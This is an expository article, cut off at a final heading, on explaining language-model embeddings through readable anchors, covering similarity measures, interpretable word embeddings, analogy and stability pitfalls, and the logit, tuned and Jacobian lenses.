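# Explaining language-model embeddings with human-readable anchors: phrases, definitions, prototypes and nearest neighbours

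## How a vector can be explained by its neighbours

A language model represents a word, a piece of a word or a longer text as an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Usually no single number has a meaning that a person could look up. One way to find out what an embedding represents is to compare it with the embeddings of things people can read, such as words, phrases, dictionary definitions or averages over many examples. These readable reference points are called anchors. The explanation is a short list of anchors whose embeddings are close to the vector, such as *river*, *shore* and *canal*.

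Researchers have long done this with the vectors of single words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe a list of the most similar words as the simplest way to visualise the meaning of an embedded word. Their example is *frog*, whose seven closest words in one set of embeddings are *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*. The list is plainly a good one, though four of its seven entries are scientific names for groups of frogs and help only a reader who already knows some zoology. (The word "anchors" is also the name of an unrelated method, with which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain the predictions of classifiers by rules.)

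### One word in two sentences

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for one occurrence of a word in one text. In the 2026 draft of their book, Jurafsky and Martin describe this as the difference between word types, which are entries in a vocabulary, and word instances.

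The static vector for *bank* has to cover both money and rivers, so it must average the two meanings or pick between them, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Both outcomes occur. *sense2vec* (2015) lists the five nearest word2vec neighbours of *bank* as *banks*, *banking*, *hsbc*, *citibank* and *lender*, none of them about rivers, presumably because the financial sense was much more common in the training text. In *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021), the GloVe vector for *bank* has both finance and riverbank words as neighbours. Neither list can explain a particular occurrence of *bank*, because the neighbours are the same whatever sentence the word appears in.

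In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) tried the same thing with contextual embeddings from BERT, an early Google language model. They ran 500,000 sentences through it, then searched for the six embeddings nearest to *bank* in "he went to a bank to get more money" and the six nearest to *bank* in "she swam close to the bank of the river". The first search returned sentences about a safety deposit box, a robbery and a branch of PNC. The second returned sentences about a canal, a canoe and a stream. The two meanings also stayed separate when they retrieved more neighbours. All twelve sentences contain the word *bank*, so a reader would learn very little from the words alone and needs the rest of each sentence to see which meaning is intended. Two queries to such an old model are only an illustration, but today's models also compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

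### How the vector for one occurrence comes about

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 in BERT). It then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. *Aligned at the Start* (2024) calls these vectors base embeddings and distinguishes them from word2vec and GloVe vectors, which are trained separately, because the model learns base embeddings during its own training. Base embeddings are still static, so *bank* has the same vector in the table whether the sentence is about a loan or a river.

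The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each with two main parts. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from other tokens, with more weight on those that score as relevant to the current token. A small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. In Jurafsky and Martin's example sentence about somebody who walks along a pond and notices a tree along the bank, attention is the step that can bring information from *pond* into the vector at *bank*.

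Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector that a token carries from layer to layer is a running sum:

vector after layer ℓ = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) prefer that name to "embedding" because they believe that part of the vector at one token often holds information about other tokens. If so, the contextual embedding of *bank* contains more than a meaning for *bank*, and its neighbours may reflect something else in the sentence. In the 2021 comparison with GloVe, for example, *river* was among BERT's nearest neighbours for *bank* in both test sentences, although one of them used *bank* in the financial sense and mentioned a river for some other reason.

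Word order also matters. BERT's attention covers the whole sentence, but models that generate text, including the GPT family, work from left to right, so attention at each token covers only that token and the ones before it. In "she swam close to the bank of the river", *river* comes after *bank*, so a left-to-right model computes its vector for *bank* from "she swam close to the bank" alone. Any riverside neighbours of that vector are therefore due to *swam*.

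### Measuring nearness

Measuring how close vectors are requires a number for each pair. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, and zero when they are at right angles. As a measure of similarity it has a drawback, which is that it favours long vectors. (The length |a| of a vector is the square root of a · a.) In embeddings built from word counts, frequent words have longer vectors, so a ranking by dot product tends to push common words up the list whatever they mean. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

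cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Projection measures how far a vector extends along a given direction. A direction is a vector of length 1, and the projection of a on a direction d is a · d. It is negative when a points away from d. Unlike the cosine, the projection depends on the length of a, so doubling that length doubles the projection.

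The following example uses three-dimensional vectors with made-up values. Let h = (2, 1, 0) be the contextual embedding of an occurrence of *bank*, and let the anchors be river = (1, 1, 0) and money = (1, 0, 1). The dot product of h with river is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and with money it is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The length of h is √5 and each anchor has length √2, so the cosines are 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 for river and 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 for money. By cosine similarity, this occurrence of *bank* is closer to river than to money. We can also project h onto the direction from money to river, which is river minus money, (0, 1, −1), divided by its length √2. The projection is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and its positive sign means that h is on the river side.

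### Score, select, return

Explanation by nearest neighbours follows a general procedure, here in the formulation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*. Given a vector h and a reference set of anchors, each with a text and a vector:

1. Compute a similarity score between h and the vector of every anchor.
2. Keep the k anchors with the highest scores.
3. Return their texts.

This procedure requires no training. It always returns k texts, even when every anchor in the set is a poor match for the vector, and it can return only texts that somebody put into the set. Methods of this kind differ mainly in four choices that the three steps leave open: the anchors, the layer, the similarity measure and k.

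The explanation can only use the text of the available anchors. If the anchors are single tokens, the answer to the river query above can at best be a word such as *shore*, whereas whole sentences can describe a woman on a river bank looking down at the water. An anchor's text can also be a description of its vector rather than the text that produced it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) works with features, which are internal vectors of a model that already have written descriptions. As a baseline, it labels a new vector with the description of the most similar feature in the training set. This baseline estimates how well a trained explainer would do if it had only memorised its examples.

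Since a token has a different vector after each layer, one also has to choose which of them to explain, and which layer the anchors' vectors should come from. Jurafsky and Martin mention two common choices, the final layer or an average of the last four. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between the vectors of all its occurrences at a single layer. Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics*, found that in BERT it falls from the lower layers to the upper ones, which confirmed an earlier result by Kawin Ethayarajh. A low layer will thus tend to give different occurrences of *bank* more similar neighbours than a high one. But the vectors of *and*, *of*, *the* and *to* also become less similar in the upper layers, and these words hardly have separate senses like those of *bank*. Two occurrences of a word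 can therefore have different neighbours even when they have the same sense.

The choice of similarity measure can change which anchor ranks first. Suppose the money anchor in the toy example were twice as long, (2, 0, 2). Its cosine with h would still be 0.63, well below river's, but its dot product with h would be 4, above river's 3. Ranking the anchors by dot product would now lead us to explain h as financial.

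There is no standard value for k, the number of neighbours listed. The baseline that copies a feature's description uses k = 1, which gives a clear label but hides any other neighbour that was almost as close. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses values from 5 to 200 to compare a word's neighbours inside a model with its neighbours in another space, such as one built from the model's answers in word-association tasks. It measures overlap, the number of neighbours that the two lists share divided by k, so two lists of five with one word in common have an overlap of 0.2. Lists of 200 are reasonable for this kind of statistic, but a person who wants to know what a vector represents will rarely read past the first ten.

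### Points and directions

Nearby anchors can explain a point, such as the embedding of one token in one text, but researchers also want to explain directions. Examples are the difference between river and money in the toy example, and a line along which a model's vectors for polite and rude sentences separate. A direction has no location in the space. It is a scale, and understanding it requires knowing what lies at both ends. Researchers can find this out by projecting every anchor onto the direction, sorting the anchors by the result, and reading the top and bottom of the list.

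These are separate tasks, and an anchor that is good for one can be useless for the other. Add a third anchor to the toy example, shore = (0, 2, 0):

| Anchor | Cosine with h | Projection on the direction from money to river |
|---|---|---|
| river (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| money (1, 0, 1) | 0.63 | −0.71 |
| shore (0, 2, 0) | 0.45 | 1.41 |

*Shore* is the best label for the positive end of the direction, but it is the worst of the three anchors for explaining the point h, behind even *money*. The discrepancy comes from the first coordinate, which is the largest entry in h. Both *river* and *money* have a 1 there, so it counts towards the cosines but cancels out when one anchor is subtracted from the other. The direction therefore does not capture whatever that coordinate stands for, perhaps that the word is a noun or a place where people go. For the same reason, h and *river* have the same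 projection, 0.71, even though they are different vectors.

A projection is also hard to interpret without knowing where the anchors themselves fall on the scale. In the toy example, a positive number means "river" and a negative one "money" only because the two anchors are equally long, which puts zero halfway between them. With the longer money anchor, (2, 0, 2), the direction changes and the projection of h on it becomes −0.41. This is still much nearer to river, now at 0, than to money, at −2.45, even though the sign is negative.

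## What earlier work on interpretable word embeddings showed

If each coordinate of an embedding had a clear meaning, a reader could interpret the embedding directly instead of comparing it with anchors. For example, the 57th number in every vector might measure how much a word has to do with food. In the 2010s, researchers tested whether static embeddings could be read this way and tried to build ones that could. They mostly used word2vec and GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates.

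### Why single coordinates mean little

Suppose we turn the whole space about its origin, applying the same rotation R to every vector. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so for any two vectors a and b

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

and every cosine stays the same as well. The coordinates do change. Take the toy vectors from the previous section, h = (2, 1, 0) for an occurrence of *bank*, river = (1, 1, 0) and money = (1, 0, 1), and rotate the first two coordinates by 45 degrees. Then h becomes (0.71, 2.12, 0), river becomes (0, 1.41, 0) and money becomes (0.71, 0.71, 1). The cosine of h with river is still 0.95 and with money still 0.63, but river's first coordinate has gone from 1 to 0. Any meaning we had read into that coordinate would be gone, while every list of neighbours would be the same as before.

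Training does not favour one orientation of the vectors over another. GloVe learns one set of vectors for words and another for the words around them, and fits their dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, up to a constant for each word. Applying the same rotation to both sets leaves every dot product unchanged, so the fit is equally good. The same is true of word2vec, which also trains on dot products. These training objectives therefore do nothing to align concepts with individual coordinates, and a concept may be spread across many of them.

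In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took the GloVe coordinates with the largest values for *mathematics* and listed the words with the most extreme values in each. One list looked like an odd mix of *kashmir*, *algorithms*, *heat* and *computational*. That coordinate also had one of the largest values for *remote*.

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, sorted 6,559 words into 110 categories, such as metals, cooking and jobs. For each coordinate of the GloVe embeddings, they compared the values of each category's words with those of all other words. One coordinate was linked mainly to the sciences, while another was weakly linked to many categories. Words for animals and tools differed slightly from other words in many coordinates.

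They also scored each coordinate for interpretability. For a category of 91 words, the average size, they took the 455 words with the highest values in a coordinate and the 455 with the lowest (five times the size of the category), and counted what percentage of the category appeared at each end. The coordinate's score is the highest percentage across all 110 categories and both ends, which is why even random vectors score above zero. GloVe coordinates averaged 12.0 and random vectors 5.1, so GloVe's coordinates have some meaning, though not much. The two spaces that Şenel and colleagues built scored 51.5 and 71.3, but high scores were to be expected because those spaces have one coordinate for each of the same 110 categories.

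In 2017, Park, Bak and Oh used methods from factor analysis to try to find a rotation that lines the coordinates up with concepts. Şenel and colleagues report that Zobnin showed in the same year that rotation cannot change the total interpretability of a space, at least on a measure of how strongly words cluster around the coordinates. Rotation can only make some coordinates clearer by making others less clear.

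### Sparse vectors

The alternative is to train new coordinates that are easier to read. When people describe something, they name a few properties it has and leave out the many it lacks. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, which a person might describe by its erratic weather and large bridges, but probably not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. This suggests using vectors that are sparse, meaning most entries are zero, and have no negative entries. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell had produced such embeddings in 2012 by factorising a matrix of co-occurrence counts.

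Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors instead. They rewrote each vector x as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary D, choosing D and the new vectors a to minimise

the sum over all words of |x − Da|² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_K|)

plus a small penalty that keeps the entries of D from growing. The first term makes the new vector reproduce the old one. The second is a charge on every non-zero coordinate, and it is what ties the result to particular axes. The vector (1, 0) incurs a charge of 1, but after a rotation by 45 degrees it is (0.71, 0.71) and incurs 1.41, although its length has not changed. "Overcomplete" means that the new vectors are longer than the old ones. GloVe's 300 coordinates became 3,000, of which 91% were zero for a typical word.

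SPINE uses a small autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The input is a word vector, and the values of the 1,000 hidden units, each between 0 and 1, become the word's new coordinates. Training penalises errors in reproducing the input and any unit whose average value over all words exceeds 0.15. It also penalises z(1 − z) for each value z, which is zero only when z is 0 or 1 and so pushes units to be either on or off. In the version built from word2vec, one of the largest coordinates for *mathematics* has *theorem*, *mathematical*, *mathematician* and *equations* as its top words. Researchers have since trained much larger sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models, and these autoencoders are one source of the "features" mentioned in the previous section.

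### The word intrusion test

Picking out good examples proves little, so both groups used a test that Chang and colleagues had devised in 2009 for topic models. It works as follows:

1. Choose a coordinate and rank the vocabulary by its value there.
2. Take the four highest words.
3. Add an intruder, which is a word from the bottom half of this ranking that is in the top tenth for some other coordinate.
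4. Shuffle the five words and ask a person which one does not belong.

If the top four words have something in common, the intruder should be easy to spot. In one item from Faruqui and colleagues, *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, the intruder is *identity*. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Three judges in their experiment found the intruder in 57% of the questions on the original vectors and 71% of those on the sparse ones. Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test with online workers, in which three people answered each question and the majority counted. The figures are percentages of intruders found:

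| Vectors | Built from GloVe | Built from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 26 |
| Sparse overcomplete | 28 | 42 |
| SPINE | 68 | 75 |

The two experiments gave different results for how hard ordinary coordinates are to interpret. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance from each of four sets of vectors, whereas the SPINE experiment covered all 300 coordinates of GloVe and word2vec, which probably explains much of the gap. The SPINE experiment also gave the older method's sparse overcomplete vectors 1,000 coordinates to match SPINE's own, although 3,000 had worked best for GloVe in the original study. SPINE's lead over the older method may therefore be somewhat inflated, but its lead over the original vectors is too large to be explained by such details.

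On the original GloVe coordinates, at least two of the three workers chose the same word in 76% of the questions, but the chosen answer was right in only 23%. In more than half of the questions, a majority therefore chose a word that was not the intruder. People can easily see an odd one out in a set like *kashmir*, *algorithms*, *heat* and *computational*, even when all four words belong to the coordinate.

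Şenel and colleagues object that the test is expensive and gives only a yes or no for each coordinate, so they proposed an automatic score. A more basic limitation is that the test uses only four words out of thousands. It measures whether the top of a ranking is coherent, so a coordinate can pass even if its middle values follow no recognizable pattern.

Readable coordinates also had a price, though not on every task. The sparse overcomplete vectors did better than the originals on average over seven benchmarks, mostly text classification, with a score of 75.2 against 71.0. But SPINE's cosines matched human ratings of word similarity less well than those of the original vectors. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. With 2,000 or more hidden units the coordinates became still more readable, and performance on other tasks dropped severely. At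 the extreme, every word could have a coordinate of its own, which would be perfectly readable and make all words equally dissimilar. (Methods such as POLAR build each coordinate from a pair of opposites instead.)

### Neighbours and analogies

Neighbour lists avoid the problem of rotation because they depend only on cosines. As Subramanian and colleagues point out, the neighbours of a word in GloVe or word2vec form a coherent group even though the coordinates do not. Researchers soon used the same search to look for relations between words. To complete "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to …", one computes

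x = king − man + woman

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with x. The well-known answer is *queen*. It seems to show that the space contains a direction from male to female, and that one can move along it from any starting word.

In practice the answer depends on the software removing the three input words from the candidates. As a made-up example, let man = (0, 0, 4), woman = (0, 1, 4), king = (4, 0, 2) and queen = (3, 3, 2). Then x = king − man + woman = (4, 1, 2), whose cosine is 0.98 with *king* and 0.88 with *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* is short compared with the length of *king*, so x stays close to *king*, and the software returns *queen* only because *king* is excluded.

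With real vectors, the analogy arithmetic usually returns one of its own input words unless these are excluded. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed input words as answers on a standard set of analogies. The nearest word to the result, x, was the one in the position of *woman* in 93% of cases and the one in the position of *king* in another 5%. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used other word2vec vectors and found that accuracy on the same set fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when input words were allowed. The most common answer in that study was instead the word in the position of *king*, so that *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *king*.

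Even when the input words are excluded, a correct answer is weak evidence for a consistent direction, because it may simply be the next nearest word. Linzen checked this by ignoring the first pair of words and returning the nearest neighbour of the third. For plurals this was right 70% of the time, since *bananas* is close to *banana*. Even moving in the opposite direction gave the correct plural in 45% of cases. Reversing the questions should also make no difference if the direction is consistent, yet accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals and their countries. The arithmetic still beat the shortcuts in every category, and in one set of vectors its overall accuracy was 0.60, against 0.24 for taking the nearest neighbour. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that the arithmetic matched human judgements better for some kinds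 of relation than for others.

The ban on returning input words as answers did the most harm in studies of social bias. For "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to …" the usual software returns *nurse*, and for "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to …" it returns *homemaker*. When Nissim and colleagues allowed every word as an answer, the results were *doctor* and *computer programmer*, the unbiased answers that the ban had ruled out. Limiting the vocabulary had a similar effect. With one formula, the answer for "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to …" was *midwife* when only the 50,000 most frequent words were allowed, and *gynecologist*, the 51,839th word, when the limit was removed. Lifting the ban and the limit changed the reference set, and so the explanation, but left the vectors the same.

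Researchers can also choose which answer to report. Nissim and colleagues reran analogies from a paper by Manzini and colleagues and checked where the published answers ranked. For "*christian* is to *familial* as *muslim* is to …", the published answer was *warzone*, which ranked 7,172nd on average. The top answer was *familial*. Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings do encode human biases, as other methods have shown, but that analogies measure them poorly.

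### Different runs, different neighbours

A word's nearest neighbours can change when the embeddings are retrained, so a neighbour list is not a fixed fact about the word. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured stability as the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two embedding spaces. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting values. For *international*, pairs of runs shared an average of four of the ten neighbours. *Metropolitan* and *national* were in all three lists, but *ballet* was missing from one and *egyptian* from another.

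Across 2,521 words and several training texts and algorithms, the average overlap was 30% for nouns, 47% for numerals and 22% for punctuation marks. These averages are low partly because some comparisons paired spaces built with different algorithms or texts. Overlap was higher when both spaces came from the same kind of text, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec. Rare words were less stable on average, but once Wendlandt and colleagues accounted for other factors, frequency explained very little of the variation, so even a common word's list may be unreliable.

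Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, asked what happens to a word's nearest neighbours when the training text changes slightly. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences often train embeddings on a small collection and treat the neighbours as evidence of how its authors think. The study used six such collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, and four algorithms. For each combination, the researchers trained 50 models on the same documents in the same order, 50 on the documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples. To make each bootstrap sample, they drew as many documents as the collection contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so some documents appear several times and more than a third are left out.

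Shuffling the documents added little to the variation from the algorithms' own randomness. Bootstrap sampling added much more, and a word near the top of one list of neighbours could drop out of the next list's top ten. The most striking example came from word2vec models of opinions from a US appeals court. In one run, the neighbours of *pregnancy* included *viability*, *abortion*, *fetus* and *gestation*. In another, they included *abdomen*, *stepfather*, *groin* and *grandmother*, and the two top-ten lists shared no words. A reader might conclude from the first list that the judges thought of pregnancy mainly in connection with abortion law, but the second list gives no reason to think so.

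Some lists were more stable. In GloVe models trained on science questions from Reddit, *selection* was the nearest neighbour of *evolution* in all seven runs that Antoniak and Mimno show, although *human* and *humans* appeared in only some of them. Court opinions are long, and one can contain most of the occurrences of a rare word, so leaving it out matters more than leaving out a short post. To reduce the instability, Antoniak and Mimno average cosine similarities over many bootstrap samples, and they found about 20 to be enough.

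This instability is a serious problem for claims about a language or a group of authors. It is less serious for explaining one trained model, because the model's vectors are fixed and the same search returns the same neighbours every time. The list of neighbours can describe that model correctly even if another training run would have produced a different list, but it does not give the word's meaning in general.

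### One vector per word

For static vectors, the readable information is in the relations between vectors, not in their original coordinates, and what a reader sees of it depends on the candidates and the training run. All of this work also assumed that each word has one vector. Nissim and colleagues mention *read*, whose present and past tense share a vector, and *Singapore*, whose city and country senses do too. For these words, an analogy between present and past tense, or between capital and country, has the same vector on both sides.

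Sparse coordinates can show that a word's vector mixes several senses. In SPINE's version of word2vec, the largest coordinates for *remote* include one whose top words are *villages*, *hamlet* and *huts* and another whose top words are *button*, *click* and *keyboard*. A reader can tell from these words that *remote* has at least two uses but, as with *bank*, can't tell which one a given sentence contains. Contextual models give a word different vectors in different contexts, and the anchors used to explain those vectors need not be vocabulary entries.

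## The model's own vocabulary as anchors

Every language model contains two sets of anchors that cover its whole vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 tokens. The embedding matrix holds the starting vector for each token. The unembedding matrix, written W_U, holds a second vector for each token, and the model uses these vectors to turn its final contextual embedding into a score for each possible next token. Researchers can compare a vector from any layer with either set without collecting example sentences.

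### Input embeddings

With the embedding matrix, the score of a token t for a vector h is

score(t) = cosine(h, e_t)

where e_t is the starting vector of t. Before the first layer, the vector at *bank* is the starting vector of *bank*, apart from any information about position that the model adds. The closest anchor is therefore *bank* itself, and the rest of the list consists of its static neighbours.

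Comparisons with input embeddings become less useful in later layers, because a left-to-right model has to predict the next token at every position. Across the layers, the vector changes from mostly identifying the current token to mostly predicting the next one. In "she swam close to the bank of the river", the last layer's vector at *bank* should give a high score to *of*. In models that use a single matrix for input and output, we expect the best-matching anchor at that position to be *bank* in the low layers and *of* in the high ones.

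### The logit lens

The scores that a model computes for the next token are called logits. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, computes them too early. It takes the vector from a middle layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

The norm step rescales the vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write it as Γh/r(h), where Γ multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and r(h) measures the overall size of the vector's entries. For a token whose row in W_U is u_t, the score is then

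score(t) = (Γu_t) · h / r(h)

r(h) is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The logit lens is therefore a nearest-neighbour search by dot product, which favours tokens with long rows.

The logit lens works to the extent that later layers leave the vector's contents where they are. The final vector is a running sum that includes h_ℓ, so in the last few layers, where little remains to be added, the lens gives nearly the model's own prediction. After a middle layer, the remaining layers may still move information from one direction to another, so the vector there is effectively in rotated coordinates relative to the anchors. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer, *red*, depends on first identifying Mars. They found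 both *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, and fragments such as *vah* and *valea* in the lower ones.

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) is meant to correct for the change of coordinates. For each layer it learns a matrix A and a constant vector b, and computes W_U norm(Ah + b). Training adjusts A and b so that the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens at every depth, but its predictions can still describe the vector poorly. On the Mars prompt, it returned *red* from 38% of the way through the layers, and *Mars* appeared only at lower ranks.

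Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the layers, A hardly changes the vector, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage comes from b. Because b is the same for every input, the improvement at these depths reflects which tokens are likely in general and doesn't help explain a particular vector.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the learned correction with a measurement of how changing the vector at layer ℓ affects the final vector. For small changes the relation is close to linear, and the Jacobian is the matrix that describes it. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes when coordinate j of the vector at layer ℓ does.

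A Jacobian holds for one prompt and one pair of positions. The J-lens averages it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over every position t of the vector that changes, every position t′ from t onwards where the change can have an effect, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. Applying the lens means replacing all later layers with this one matrix:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

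A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts helps separate two kinds of effect that a single Jacobian mixes. Suppose a vector contains some information about spiders. Slightly more of it makes *8* more likely in a question about legs and may favour *web* in a story about a cellar. Across many contexts, the same information also makes the model somewhat more likely to produce the word *spider*, now or later. The average keeps this recurring effect, while the context-specific effects differ from each other and mostly cancel.

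Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. They write the Jacobian for a context c as a shared part S plus a specific part R_c. For a direction v, the squared length of the average of R_c v is

average of (R_c v) · (R_c′ v) over independently drawn contexts c and c′

If the specific responses in different contexts are nearly at right angles, these dot products are near zero and only S remains. But an average need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it, and such a mismatch has been found in four open models. The J-lens therefore only approximates even the effects it averages, and whether its anchors matter in a given prompt has to be tested.

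In the original experiments, the J-lens already beat the logit and tuned lenses with ten prompts, so a thousand is more than necessary.

### A vector for each token at each layer

The J-lens can also be read as a change of anchors. Instead of carrying h forward to the final layer, one can carry each token's unembedding vector back to layer ℓ:

v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t

Here u_t includes the learned factors of the norm step, and the superscript T means that rows and columns are exchanged. Up to the rescaling in the norm step, the J-lens score of t is the dot product v_t · h. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also interprets v_t as the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average.

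The toy vectors from the first section show how later layers can change the ranking. Let h = (2, 1, 0), and let the unembedding vectors be river = (1, 1, 0) and money = (1, 0, 1). Ignoring the norm step, the logit lens gives river a score of 3 and money a score of 2. Suppose the later layers, on average, swap the second and third coordinates. Then J_ℓ h = (2, 0, 1), and the scores become 2 for river and 3 for money. Equivalently, the anchors at this layer are (1, 0, 1) for river and (1, 1, 0) for money, so the logit lens ranked the words incorrectly because it used the final layer's anchors.

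These vectors can also be anchors for labelling the two ends of a direction, as in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026).

### Swapping and removing directions

A list of tokens may look sensible even if the model makes no use of the directions behind it. To check, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. With v_s for the concept that is present and v_t for its replacement, they split the vector into

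h = a v_s + b v_t + r

where r is at right angles to both, and replaced it with

h′ = b v_s + a v_t + r

They made this change at every token position in a range of middle layers and let the model continue. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed *spider*, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping *spider* for *ant* changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, *fight* appeared in the readout before the model had written the second line. Swapping it for *light* changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme.

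On 50 factual prompts with one unspoken step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the step took effect about 17% earlier in the model, by the median, than swapping the answer. The two swaps would have taken effect at the same depth if the vector for *spider*, for example, contained a little of the vector for *8* and the first swap simply inserted a new answer.

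The results were less uniform when the researchers used one swap for many questions. If they exchange *France* for *China*, the model's answers about the capital, language and continent should all change. They tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps each. Of the 192 swaps, 76 put the expected answer first, and 101 did so at double strength. At normal strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 cases and swaps of numbers in none. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the vectors for number tokens are poor anchors for its numbers. Failures were most common where the original concept's vector had a low cosine with h before the swap.

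In another test, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over prompts that imply the same unspoken concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into its best approximation by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the approximation gave the predicted new answer in 61% of 90 prompts, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping the remainder succeeded in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-lens components fixed. In this kind of task, the small part of a vector that tokens can describe has most of the effect.

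Removing directions gives a similar result. The researchers set the components along the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero at every position in a range of layers, except those for tokens that the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage was almost unaffected.

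The J-lens may list a concept even in tasks where that concept has no influence on what the model is doing, and may omit a concept that does have an influence. Given a Spanish passage, it listed *Spanish* about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed the language the model named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, yet the J-lens listed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long a line was.

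### The first third of the layers

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain little that single words could express or whether the lens fails to read such content.

Later work suggests that the lens causes at least part of the problem. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaged Jacobian would equal the best linear prediction of the later vectors if embeddings were Gaussian, but they aren't, and the true relation isn't linear either. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the resulting errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Ostrow and colleagues object that real embeddings are too far from Gaussian for the argument to explain the lens, though this does not affect the measured errors. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia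 and Nanda, 2026) introduces a variant that returns far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and sometimes finds concepts that the J-lens never does. Removing the variant's directions also had a larger effect on the model, so the additional words are not just plausible-looking noise.

A lens that predicts a model's output early has not necessarily found what the model computes on the way there, so comparing lenses by how well they predict the output can test the wrong thing. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* checks whether each lens recovers the model's own next token, and finds that the J-lens does this less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the output through most of the network. But on six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, it was the best of the three at listing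 that step, by a small margin over the logit lens on two sets and a large one on four.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

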